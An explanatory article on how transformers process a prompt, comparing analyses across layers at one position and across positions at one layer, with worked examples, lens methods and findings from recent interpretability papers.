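# Depth-wise and position-wise analysis of transformers: what each shows about how a language model processes a prompt

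## How a prompt becomes a grid of layers and positions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes a grid of intermediate vectors, with one vector at each layer of the network for each position in the prompt. Researchers study how a model processes a prompt with both depth-wise analysis, which compares vectors from different layers at one position, and position-wise analysis, which compares vectors from different positions at one layer. The two are easy to confuse because each yields a series of vectors that changes step by step. But each step is a move to another layer in the first case and to another position in the second, so a conclusion that holds for one series need not hold for the other.

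### From text to vectors

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is" has ten tokens if each word and the question mark counts as one. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) used this prompt in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* to follow the last token's path through several models.

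| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | What | is | the | capital | of | France | ? | The | capital | is |

(Many models also add a start-of-text marker at the front, which would make eleven tokens.) A position is a place in the prompt, and a token is the piece of text there. The difference matters even in this short prompt, because "capital" appears at positions 4 and 9, and "is" at positions 2 and 10.

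A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the embedding to a definition without context, which is enough to guess that "pie" might follow "apple". Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

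*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a "zero-layer" transformer, which has no layers between input and output. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so at best it reproduces the statistics of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the France prompt, it would make the same prediction at positions 2 and 10, because both hold the word "is". To predict "Paris", the model needs layers that bring information from position 6 into the vector at position 10.

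### What one layer does

Take a model with 32 layers, a common depth for models of seven or eight billion parameters. Write x_t^l for the vector that the model holds at position t after layer l. This vector is the hidden state, and x_t^0 is the embedding. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds something to the hidden state:

x_t^(l+1) = x_t^l + attention + MLP

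The attention term depends on the states x_1^l, …, x_t^l at the present position and all earlier ones. The MLP term depends only on x_t^l plus the attention term that the layer has just added at the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the update this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before attention and the MLP, arguing that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map plus a constant, most of which neighbouring weights can absorb.

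Attention runs several units, called heads, in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position 10, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each of positions 1 to 10, divides each result by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, and applies softmax to get ten weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each of the ten values by its weight, adds them up, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at position 10. If position 6 gets most of the weight, the head adds mostly information from "France" to the hidden state at "is".

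A causal mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero, so a head at "France" (position 6) can use information from "What is the capital of France" but not from later positions such as position 10.

Elhage and colleagues rewrite a head's computation in a way that brings out the two axes. If A is the table of attention weights, W_V the value matrix and W_O the output matrix, the head's output is

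h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

In an attention head, the attention pattern A only combines vectors across positions, while W_O W_V transforms the contents of each vector on its own. We can therefore study where information comes from separately from what the head moves.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each component through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at all ten positions and takes input only from the position it is updating. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) describes attention as the only operation that mixes information across positions. If attention were removed from all 32 layers, the model would have to predict the token after position 10 from "is" alone, however much the MLPs computed. This is also true of newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks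 a few of many MLPs for each token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that the router's choice affects only which parameters compute the MLP update.

Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the state is a running sum. After 32 layers it consists of the embedding, 32 attention terms and 32 MLP terms. Elhage and colleagues call the sequence of these sums at one position the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to all higher layers unless one of them cancels it. The state x_10^21 contains the same 41 terms as x_10^20 plus two more, so some resemblance between neighbouring layers follows from the architecture, whatever the layers have learned.

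### Which states can influence which

Ten positions and 32 layers give 320 hidden states, not counting the ten embeddings. They form a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each position is a column of 32 states, and each layer is a row of ten.

The update rule fixes which of these states can depend on which. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of past states within reach of position t at layer l as

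R(t, l) = {(t′, l′) : t′ < t, l′ < l}

The state at layer l and position t also depends on the lower-layer states at position t, which reach layer l through the residual stream. Each state therefore depends only on states in lower layers, at its own position and earlier ones. Its direct input comes from the layer just below, and information from further down reaches it through the layers between.

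The state at position 6, "France", after layer 10 can be influenced by 54 others, nine in lower layers at its own position and 45 in lower layers at the five earlier positions. It can influence 110 states, those at positions 6 to 10 in layers 11 to 32. The remaining 155 of the other 319 states have no connection to it in either direction. These include the other nine states in layer 10, because states in the same layer don't depend on each other, and the 110 states at earlier positions in higher layers. The model may compute a great deal at position 5 in layers 11 to 32, but none of it is available to position 6 at layer 10. Wang and colleagues describe past computation as "depth-frozen" for this reason. If a result first appears at layer 20, every later position can use it only above layer 20.

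The mask also prevents later tokens from affecting the states at earlier positions. Replacing "France" with "Peru" leaves the 160 states at positions 1 to 5 unchanged. At every layer, the state at the first "capital" therefore carries no information about which country is coming, though the state at the second "capital" may. Companies that run language models rely on earlier states being unaffected by later text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that when two requests begin with the same text, a server can compute the keys and values of the shared beginning once and use them for both. This would give wrong results if the later text affected those keys and values.

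Some models narrow the reach further with sliding-window attention, in which a layer draws only on the last w positions, including the current one. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (Yang, 2026) gives a general rule for finding which input positions a state depends on. Before the first layer, each position depends only on itself. Each layer then adds all the input positions that the positions it draws on already depended on. With a window of four, position 10 depends on positions 7 to 10 after one layer, on 4 to 10 after two, and on the whole prompt after three. Information from "France" at position 6 therefore needs at least two layers to reach position 10, the last in the prompt, and must pass through a position in between.

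All of this concerns possible influence. A trained model may not use every path that the architecture allows, but, as Yang notes, training cannot create a path that the architecture rules out. Experiments support both points. Yang trained a model whose attention stayed within fixed blocks of text, and tested it on picking a token from four candidates. When the source was in another block, accuracy was exactly 25 per cent, which is chance.

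DeLise and Cromelin tested cases where a path does exist. They fed long texts to five models while keeping the keys and values of only the latest 512 positions, then asked for a secret code whose keys and values had just dropped out. The models could retrieve the code only through later positions that had taken up the information while its keys and values were still available. All five models had such a route. Chance was again 25 per cent, and accuracy ranged from 32 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 100 for Muse Glimmer, with Llama 3.1 8B at 82 and Mistral 7B at 97, a spread that a diagram of allowed paths would not have predicted. The published designs of Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer use sliding windows, which may have taught them to pass information forward in this way, but five models are too few to settle that.

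Derivatives give a first measure of how strongly one state influences another on a particular prompt. For a chosen state, say position 6 at layer 10, we compute its derivative with respect to every state below and to the left, and the derivative of every state above and to the right with respect to it. Each derivative is a matrix, which we reduce to a single number and show as a colour on the grid. The resulting heatmap has two filled rectangles, one ending at the chosen state and one starting from it, and is zero everywhere else. The colours within the rectangles differ from prompt to prompt.

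Such a map needs care on two counts. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and the effect of deleting or replacing a state may be quite different. The numbers also depend on how one rescales the states, for which there is no obvious right choice. Aubry and colleagues found that in most of the models they examined the length of the hidden state grows roughly exponentially with depth, so the same absolute change is large at layer 2 and negligible at layer 30. (The same paper compares derivatives of single layers, called block Jacobians, with one another, which is a different use of them.)

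At position 6, a state in layer 2 can influence 150 others, while a state in layer 30 can influence only ten. This suggests that lower layers may prepare information for later positions while upper layers mainly help predict the next token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this. When Llama 3.1 70B worked on school mathematics problems, skipping a single layer in the second half of the network clearly changed the prediction at the current position but had minimal effect on predictions at later ones. The shape of the grid alone could not have established this, since even ten reachable states would be enough to pass information on.

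### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

The hardware computes layer 1 for all ten positions at once, then layer 2, and so on up to layer 32, rather than going through the prompt from left to right. This takes 32 sequential steps, instead of the 320 needed to compute one state at a time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dependency rule, since no state depends on another state in its own row and only the layers have to be computed in order. Engineers call this phase prefill. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes how it can also be run on one chunk of the prompt at a time.

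Apart from rounding, a model computes the same states whether it processes the tokens one at a time or in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin describe an eleven-token text as eleven successive passes through the same weights. Describing it as a single parallel pass is also mathematically correct, but only one of the two descriptions matches the timing on a given machine.

Within a prompt, position 10 comes after position 6 in the sense that it can draw on more of the text, not that the model computes it later. When the model processes the whole prompt at once, it computes the state of position 10 at layer 5 well before the state of position 1 at layer 32. A change from left to right along a row therefore doesn't show a process unfolding, at least not in the way that a change from bottom to top of a column does.

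The model processes the prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time. Suppose it samples "Paris" from the probabilities at position 10. That token becomes position 11, and the model runs all 32 layers again to compute one new column of 32 states. It does not recompute the first ten columns because it has stored their keys and values in the KV cache, and the new position uses these at every layer. The model can't sample the next token until this pass ends, so a five-token answer takes five passes, including the one over the prompt, for a total of 160 layer steps in sequence.

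Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes two clocks, one that counts layers and one that counts generated tokens. The layer clock completes a full run for each generated token. In generated text, position follows the order in which the tokens are produced.

Generation also adds an arrow to the grid that the prompt does not have. The choice of "Paris" depends on the topmost state at position 10, and the embedding of "Paris" is the lowest vector at position 11. Through the sampled token, and only through it, the result of the top layer gets back to the bottom. Wang and colleagues stress how narrow this route is. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it is a vector with thousands of components. (Their own model widens the route by feeding the top state back in along with the token.)

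### The two analyses

Depth-wise analysis holds the position fixed and compares layers. Applied to the last position of the France prompt, it covers 32 of the 320 states, from x_10^1 to x_10^32. Each state is the previous one plus an update, and the last yields the prediction. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) takes this approach. It follows the hidden state at a target position up through the layers and examines, at each layer, which states could still lead to a good prediction if the remaining layers ran as usual. Beckmann and Queloz also take this perspective to explain transformers to philosophers, because the model applies the same operations to every token, so one token's path gives a fair idea of the whole.

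At every layer, however, attention can bring information into the column at position 10 from the nine columns to its left. Beckmann and Butlin count the links involved. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links, each a vector of 128 numbers. The same count gives 2,304 links for position 10 of the France prompt in a 32-layer model with eight sets per layer. When the state at position 10 changes sharply between two layers, the cause may be the MLP at that position, or attention may have brought in something the model computed many layers earlier at another position.

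Position-wise analysis holds the layer fixed and compares positions. At layer 20, these are the ten states x_1^20 to x_10^20. They belong to ten different computations rather than to successive stages of one. The computations started from different tokens and have gone through the same 20 layers, but they share part of their past. Everything that can influence position 9 at layer 20 can also influence position 10 at layer 20, and position 10 has its own column in addition. Each position predicts its own next token, and the correct one is "of" at position 4, "France" at position 5 and "Paris" at position 10.

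A difference between two states in the same row can therefore come from the token, the amount of context or the prediction the model is computing. The two occurrences of "capital" allow a cleaner comparison than most pairs because the token is the same. In models that bring in position only through attention, as many now do, the two embeddings are identical, so any difference between x_4^20 and x_9^20 originates in attention in the layers below.

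Beckmann and Butlin sketch an example in which the relevant computation runs across both layers and positions. To continue "Michael Jordan plays", one attention head moves information about "Michael" from position 1 to position 2. MLPs at position 2 combine it with "Jordan" and add what the model has stored about the player, including the sport. A second head then moves the result to position 3, where the model predicts "basketball". A depth-wise reading of position 3 would show the sport appearing at the layer of the second head, but not that MLPs at position 2 had retrieved it. A position-wise reading of a layer between the two heads would find the sport at position 2 but not at position 3, and would not show whether it later reaches position 3.

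## Comparing layers at one position

At the last position of the France prompt, the model uses the unembedding matrix to turn only the top state into a prediction, not the 31 states below it. To find the layer at which "Paris" becomes the most likely prediction, researchers need a readout, or lens, that turns an intermediate state into a prediction. They can also remove a layer and measure how the prediction changes, or measure the state's path through the layers without using predictions.

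### Reading a prediction from an intermediate state

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It treats the state after layer l as though it were the last one, and applies the final layer normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this omits. The model's real scores for the next token, called logits, are

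LayerNorm(x^l + updates from all later layers) · W_U

while the logit lens computes

LayerNorm(x^l) · W_U

The logit lens sets every later layer's update to zero. This works if all layers represent the same information in the same way, and if the later updates don't contain a constant part that the final map relies on. The first condition is plausible because each layer adds its update to a running sum, the residual stream, but the architecture doesn't enforce it.

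Suppose a state had only two components, and the unembedding matrix used the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Lyon". Layer 15 might store the answer "Paris" as (0, 1), and layer 25 might then add (1, −1) to turn it into (1, 0). The model would predict "Paris", but the logit lens would show "Lyon" at layer 15. The state at layer 15 would already contain the answer in a form that later layers could use, but not yet in the form that the logit lens assumes.

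The lens has similar problems in real models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. In the France prompt, the lens would read "is" at the position of "is". In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the text they show, though a better readout did.

The logit lens can mislead even when its guesses look sensible, because its readout is biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item over many positions, and compared this with the same average for the final layer. The two averages should agree if the lens merely has less information at earlier layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.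 For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. So when the logit lens shows a word gaining probability from layer to layer, some of the gain may come from the readout's bias shrinking.

The tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

TunedLens_l(x^l) = LogitLens(A_l x^l + b_l)

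The vector represents the average of the later updates, and the matrix converts one layer's representation into the final layer's. In the two-component example, A_15 would swap the components. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, not the model, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction on the same text. It ran for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. The resulting readouts were much less biased and predicted the text better at every depth. A correction trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, but less well on layers whose states had a different statistical spread. This suggests that the representation mostly changes gradually across layers.

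The tuned lens can also err in the other direction, by showing an answer too early. Suppose the state at layer 10 contains "France" but the model has not yet looked up the capital. A matrix that maps "France" towards "Paris" would lower the training loss, so the lens may learn to do the lookup itself. Belrose and colleagues limit this risk by training the lens on the model's predictions instead of the true next token, so it isn't rewarded for predicting that token better than the model does. They also identified the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens and deleted them from the model's own states, which tended to change the model's output disproportionately. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, but it doesn't show at which layer the model turns those features into an answer.

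Both lenses also predict only the token that follows the position they are applied to. The token after "France" in the prompt is a question mark, so a good lens at position 6 should output "?", even if the state there holds everything about France that the model will use at position 10. If a readout doesn't show some information, that is therefore only weak evidence that the state lacks it.

### Removing and swapping layers

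Interventions can test what a layer contributes without a readout. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, so that the state passed unchanged from the layer below to the layer above. In a separate experiment, they swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. The models had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the test text was a million tokens long.

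Deleting one layer or swapping two left the models with 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, except at the very bottom and sometimes the very top. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some neighbouring layers can work in either order. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. They infer that the first layer acts more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in Pythia as deleting the first, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

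From these results, together with the logit lens and counts of certain types of neuron, they propose that inference goes through four stages.

| Stage | Where | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention falls mostly on the previous five tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle layers | Builds up features of the text from context | Earlier studies could decode facts, places and dates increasingly well here; the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
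| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turns features into candidate next tokens | "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, appear and peak at about 85 per cent of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | "Suppression neurons", which lower scores, outnumber prediction neurons |

Ensembling is the idea that many neurons contribute to predicting the next token, so losing a few does little damage. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several prediction or suppression neurons beat those that used only one, and sometimes beat the model's own top prediction.

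Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide quite different patterns for particular kinds of token. The border between the second and third stages is especially uncertain because it rests partly on the logit lens. A flat readout in the first half of the network could mean that the model has made little progress towards a prediction, or that the lens can't yet detect it. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions of the text generally improved with each layer and converged smoothly to the final prediction. The change at mid-depth may therefore be less abrupt than the logit lens suggests.

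The results of deleting a layer can also be ambiguous. Other layers may make up for the missing one, so a small effect doesn't mean the layer normally does little. Deletion also removes the layer at every position, so if a model without layer 12 no longer answers "Paris", the damage may have happened at "France" rather than at the final "is".

### How much the later layers add

If the second half of a network mainly turns existing features into a prediction, deeper models may not carry out longer chains of reasoning in a single pass. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the state it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again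 only in the last few layers.

The direction of the updates changed at the same depth. In much of the first half, updates pointed slightly against the existing state, which suggests that layers were erasing some of it. In the second half, they pointed along the state and strengthened what was already there. The logit lens's top five predictions also began to overlap strongly with the final top five at about this depth.

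Late layers matter about as much to the current prediction as earlier ones, but in experiments, skipping a late layer only slightly changed the updates of the layers above it. Late layers therefore seem to work largely independently of one another, whereas layers in the first half build on one another's results.

A stricter test is whether harder problems use more layers. To answer a question with two steps, such as the capital of the country where someone was born, the model must find the country before it can look up the capital. If it does both within one pass, the second lookup has to take place in a higher layer. Csordás and colleagues measured the effect e_l of skipping each layer l on computations at later positions, and averaged the layer numbers with these effects as weights:

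depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score would rise if harder problems made more use of the upper layers, but it did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. The samples were small, with 20 problems at each level, and a problem's difficulty is only a rough guide to how many sequential steps it requires. Still, the result was the same for two quite different kinds of question.

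They also asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one does not. For each pair of layers, one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and one from Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up both models. They concluded that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that performs new computations in its extra layers. This is suggestive, but even the best linear map leaves an error, which would include anything that only the larger model computes.

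*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) looked for conditions under which models use more of their depth. It covers Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Models of a given size share the same architecture, so differences between them can be attributed to training. The models under-used their depth across sizes, training methods and task demands. However, the paper measures depth use with the direction of updates and the logit lens, so its measures share the weaknesses of both, and it calls for better-validated ones.

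The architecture does not seem to make this pattern inevitable. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and in the few examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used more layers. In most of their examples, a pretrained Llama model that they fine-tuned on the same kind of problem did not behave this way. Pretraining on general text may be part of the reason, since a model then uses much of its capacity to match the probabilities of words that nobody could predict with confidence.

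### Tokens that settle late

The depth at which a prediction settles also varies from token to token, which might indicate how much work each token needs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* to build a measure of reasoning effort called the Deep-Thinking Ratio. While a model writes an answer, they apply the logit lens at every layer and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between each layer's distribution and the final layer's. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The token counts as "deep-thinking" if its settling depth is in roughly the top 15 per cent of layers, which means layer 31 or higher in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B. The ratio is the share of such tokens in the answer.

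Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question in four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, using eight variants of reasoning models. They sorted the answers into five bins by ratio and correlated each bin's ratio with its average accuracy. Across the 32 combinations of model and problem set, the average correlation was 0.687. Answer length had an average correlation of −0.594 with accuracy, so longer answers were usually less accurate. The best measure of the model's confidence had a correlation of 0.605.

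Correlations over five bin averages look much stronger than correlations over individual answers would, because averaging removes most of the scatter. The reported correlations also ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. Chen and colleagues tested the ratio more directly by using it to choose between answers to the same question. They sampled 48 answers, kept the half with the highest ratio over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.7 per cent for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. The ratio seems to carry some information about the quality of an answer.

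It is more doubtful whether the measure captures thinking. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied a version of it to three smaller reasoning models and found that 46 to 76 per cent of generated tokens counted as deep. Most of these were spaces, punctuation marks and function words such as "the". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late settling marks the difficult steps. It also differs from an example from Chen and colleagues, in which words like "and" and "is" often settle early while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settle late.

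Part of the disagreement may come from how the settling layer is defined. Chen and colleagues use the first layer at which the prediction comes close to the final one, even if it later moves away. Yauw and colleagues require it to stay close from that layer on. A token whose prediction comes close at layer 10, drifts away and returns for good at layer 33 would count as shallow under the first rule and deep under the second. The stricter rule can only raise the share of deep tokens, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference.

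Yauw and colleagues suggest combining the ratio with a measure that picks out tokens whose top state is unusually informative about the correct answer. Between 63 and 94 per cent of these tokens were also deep, depending on the model and task. However, around half or more of all tokens counted as deep, so a large overlap would arise by chance.

A more basic problem is that both versions use the logit lens. If a token settles late, the model may have kept revising its prediction, or it may have had the prediction early but in a form that the lens could not decode. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would help distinguish these cases. Until then, the ratio seems more useful for ranking answers from the same model than for identifying which parts of an answer required the most computation.

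### How straight the path is

Instead of decoding the states at a position, we can treat them as points along a path and ask what shape it has. Aubry and colleagues measure straightness with the line-shape score. They rescale each step from one layer to the next to length one, join the rescaled steps end to end, and divide the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. If u_1, …, u_L are the rescaled steps,

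line-shape score = L / ‖u_1 + … + u_L‖

A perfectly straight path covers a distance of L and scores 1. Paths that bend or double back cover less distance and score higher.

To interpret a score, we need to know what unrelated steps would give. The squared distance from start to finish is

‖u_1 + … + u_L‖² = L + 2 Σ u_l · u_m, summed over all pairs with l < m

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the products in the sum are close to zero. The distance is then √L and the score is L/√L, or √L. For 32 layers this is about 5.7.

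Aubry and colleagues report an average score of 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for the same kinds of model before training. Steps at right angles to each other would score 6.54 in a model of about 43 layers, which is a plausible average depth for a sample that includes models with as many as 80. Training makes the paths straighter, but they remain far from straight. With 32 layers, a score of 4.25 means 32 unit steps cover a distance of 7.5, compared with 5.7 for steps at right angles and 32 for a straight line. The average cosine between two steps would be about 0.025. Aubry and colleagues describe this as "a considerable degree of linearity", which seems too strong except as a comparison with untrained models.

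The score also ignores how long the real steps are, and these differ a great deal because the state grows with depth. To test how closely this growth follows an exponential, Aubry and colleagues compute the growth rate at each layer,

α_t^l = ln(‖x_t^l‖ / ‖x_t^(l−1)‖)

and divide its variance across layers by the square of its average. Under exact exponential growth, the rate is the same at every layer and the result is zero. By contrast, a state whose length rose by equal amounts from 1 to 33 over 32 layers would score about 1.5. In most trained models the values were low, while untrained models took steps of roughly equal length. Under certain assumptions, both the growth and the extra straightness would follow if different layers stretched the state along the same directions, which is what depth-wise coupling measures.

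Exponential growth might seem to conflict with the drop in relative update size that Csordás and colleagues found halfway up Llama 3.1 70B. The two are compatible because growth depends on direction as well as size. If an update is r times as long as the state and has cosine c with it, the squared length of the state is multiplied by

1 + 2rc + r²

An update with r = 0.4 and c = −0.05 gives 1.12, and so does one with r = 0.2 and c = 0.2. Large updates that partly erase the state can therefore produce the same growth as small updates that reinforce it. Csordás and colleagues describe roughly this change from the first half of the layers to the second. The curve of lengths can stay smooth even when what the layers do changes markedly.

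### Whether a linear map can describe a layer

In this literature, "linear" can also describe dynamics in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present one. Linear dynamics don't have to produce a straight path, meaning one whose steps all point the same way. For example, a rotation is a linear map, but repeating it moves a point around a circle.

*Lines of Thought* (Sarfati and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent linear account of how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. According to *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026), this account models each step of a prompt's path through the layers as a rotation and a stretch plus random noise. Because it assumes linearity, a good fit would show that a linear map is a useful summary, but not that the layers are linear.

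Quemy tested the assumption on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using an average path for each token in the vocabulary. The path for "dog" averages the states at all positions where "dog" comes next, such as the position of "the" in "he walked the dog". After reducing each state to 16 numbers, Quemy compared an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) with a quadratic one, which also uses products of pairs of those numbers. The quadratic map predicted the steps of held-out tokens better at all 12 transitions between layers in the smaller model and all 24 in the larger. In the smaller model, it explained a median of 83 per cent of the variance in the steps, against 69 per cent for the affine map.

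Most of that advantage came from the reduction. Quemy built an artificial flow that was affine by construction and reduced it to 16 numbers in the same way. The quadratic map still did better at every transition, by 88 per cent of its margin on the real flow. At the full width of 768 numbers, allowing the map to be nonlinear raised the explained variance for average paths by only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

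About 3 per cent of the step was non-affine for average paths, compared with a median of 17 per cent for single states (range 2 to 25). Averaging over contexts removes much of what a layer does in response to a particular text. The linear and nonlinear accounts are therefore closer than their titles suggest. A linear map describes how the average state moves well, but it describes how a model processes a given prompt noticeably less well, at least in these two small models.

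The simple account also fails when used to simulate whole paths. Quemy generated paths from the fitted equations, drawing fresh noise at every layer, and halfway through the network the simulated states were only about half as spread out as the real ones. When each simulated token instead took its deviations at every layer from a single real token, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real value, except after the final layer. A token's deviations thus seem to persist through the layers, and drawing fresh noise at each layer discards that persistence.

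### Turning angles and the type of task

A path's shape might also depend on what the model has to do. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the angle between each step and the next,

κ^l = arccos( v^l · v^(l+1) / (‖v^l‖ ‖v^(l+1)‖) ), where v^l = x^l − x^(l−1)

and averaged it over the layers. A straight path has an angle of zero, and steps at right angles have one of 1.57 radians. They used GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 30 short prompts for each of five kinds of task. The average angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for prompts that called for several steps of reasoning, 0.54 to 0.61 for analogies, and 0.27 to 0.31 for slight rewordings such as "cat" and "a cat". The turning was sharpest between about 20 and 45 per cent of the way up.

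As a control, Pandey and colleagues ran the prompts through untrained models with the same architecture. The differences in curvature between kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians and were no longer statistically significant, so the architecture alone does not produce them. Other controls shuffled the order of the layers, randomised the category labels or changed the method of drawing the paths in two dimensions. They say the effects remained under all of these, but for curvature they give a figure only for the untrained models.

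The controls don't rule out effects from other differences between the prompts. A reasoning prompt differs from "a cat" in vocabulary, grammar and probably length, any of which could bend the path. A fairer comparison would use pairs of prompts with nearly the same words, only one of which needs reasoning. The paths are also mostly averages over all the positions in a prompt, so they may not resemble the path at any single position.

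This averaging may partly explain why the angles are so small. If each step turned by 0.8 radians and the alignment between steps faded at a constant rate as they got further apart, the path over 32 layers would have a line-shape score of about 2.5. That is much straighter than the paths Aubry and colleagues found for single positions, which scored 4.25. The models also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to doubt that the angles apply to individual positions.

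Pandey and colleagues also tracked words with two meanings, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about savings. They report that in GPT-2 the word's states in the two sentences moved apart from about a fifth of the way up the layers and ended 5.6 times as far apart as they began. However, in the caption to their plot of this effect, they give the ratio as 6.5 and attribute it to "mock data". Until someone else repeats the measurements, it is hard to know how far to trust the reported figures, including those for curvature.

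### When a prediction changes and where the cause lies

Even if a well-trained tuned lens showed "Paris" becoming the top guess at layer 20 of the final position, it would not show where the answer was computed. As with Michael Jordan's sport, attention may have copied the finished answer from an earlier position, or it may have copied only the country, which the MLPs at position 10 then used to produce the capital. Measures of the path's shape have the same limitation, because they count an update from attention as a step like any other.

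Csordás and colleagues erase the state at a single position and layer by replacing it with an average state that carries no specific information, then measure how much the answer changes. If erasing the state at some layer no longer matters, the model has already taken the information it uses from that position. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network but had very little effect after that. This method requires intervening at other positions, however, so it goes beyond comparing layers at one position. In the France prompt, the same experiment might show that the answer no longer depends on the state at "France" after layer 16, but it would not show whether attention had by then passed on the country or its capital.

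## Comparing positions at one layer

We can join the ten states of the France prompt at layer 20 in the order of the text and study the path they make, even though each belongs to a different computation. A fairly straight path may mean that the model can predict the next state from the last few, and if each state resembles earlier ones, the model may be carrying information forward. Researchers have found both patterns, although each has several possible causes.

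### Turning angles along a row

At a fixed layer, the transition vector is the step from one position to the next:

v_t = x_(t+1) − x_t

The turning angle θ_t is the angle between v_t and v_(t+1), calculated as Pandey and colleagues did for steps between layers. The curvature of a text at that layer is the average of these angles. A text with ten positions has nine steps, and so eight angles to average.

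If states had only two components, the path (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) would have steps (1,0) and (0,1), so it would turn by 90 degrees. The path (0,0), (1,0), (2,0.2) would have steps (1,0) and (1,0.2), so it would turn by only about 11 degrees. Both paths start with the same two points, and continuing from them in a straight line gives (2,0) as the third. That guess is close for the second path but far off for the first.

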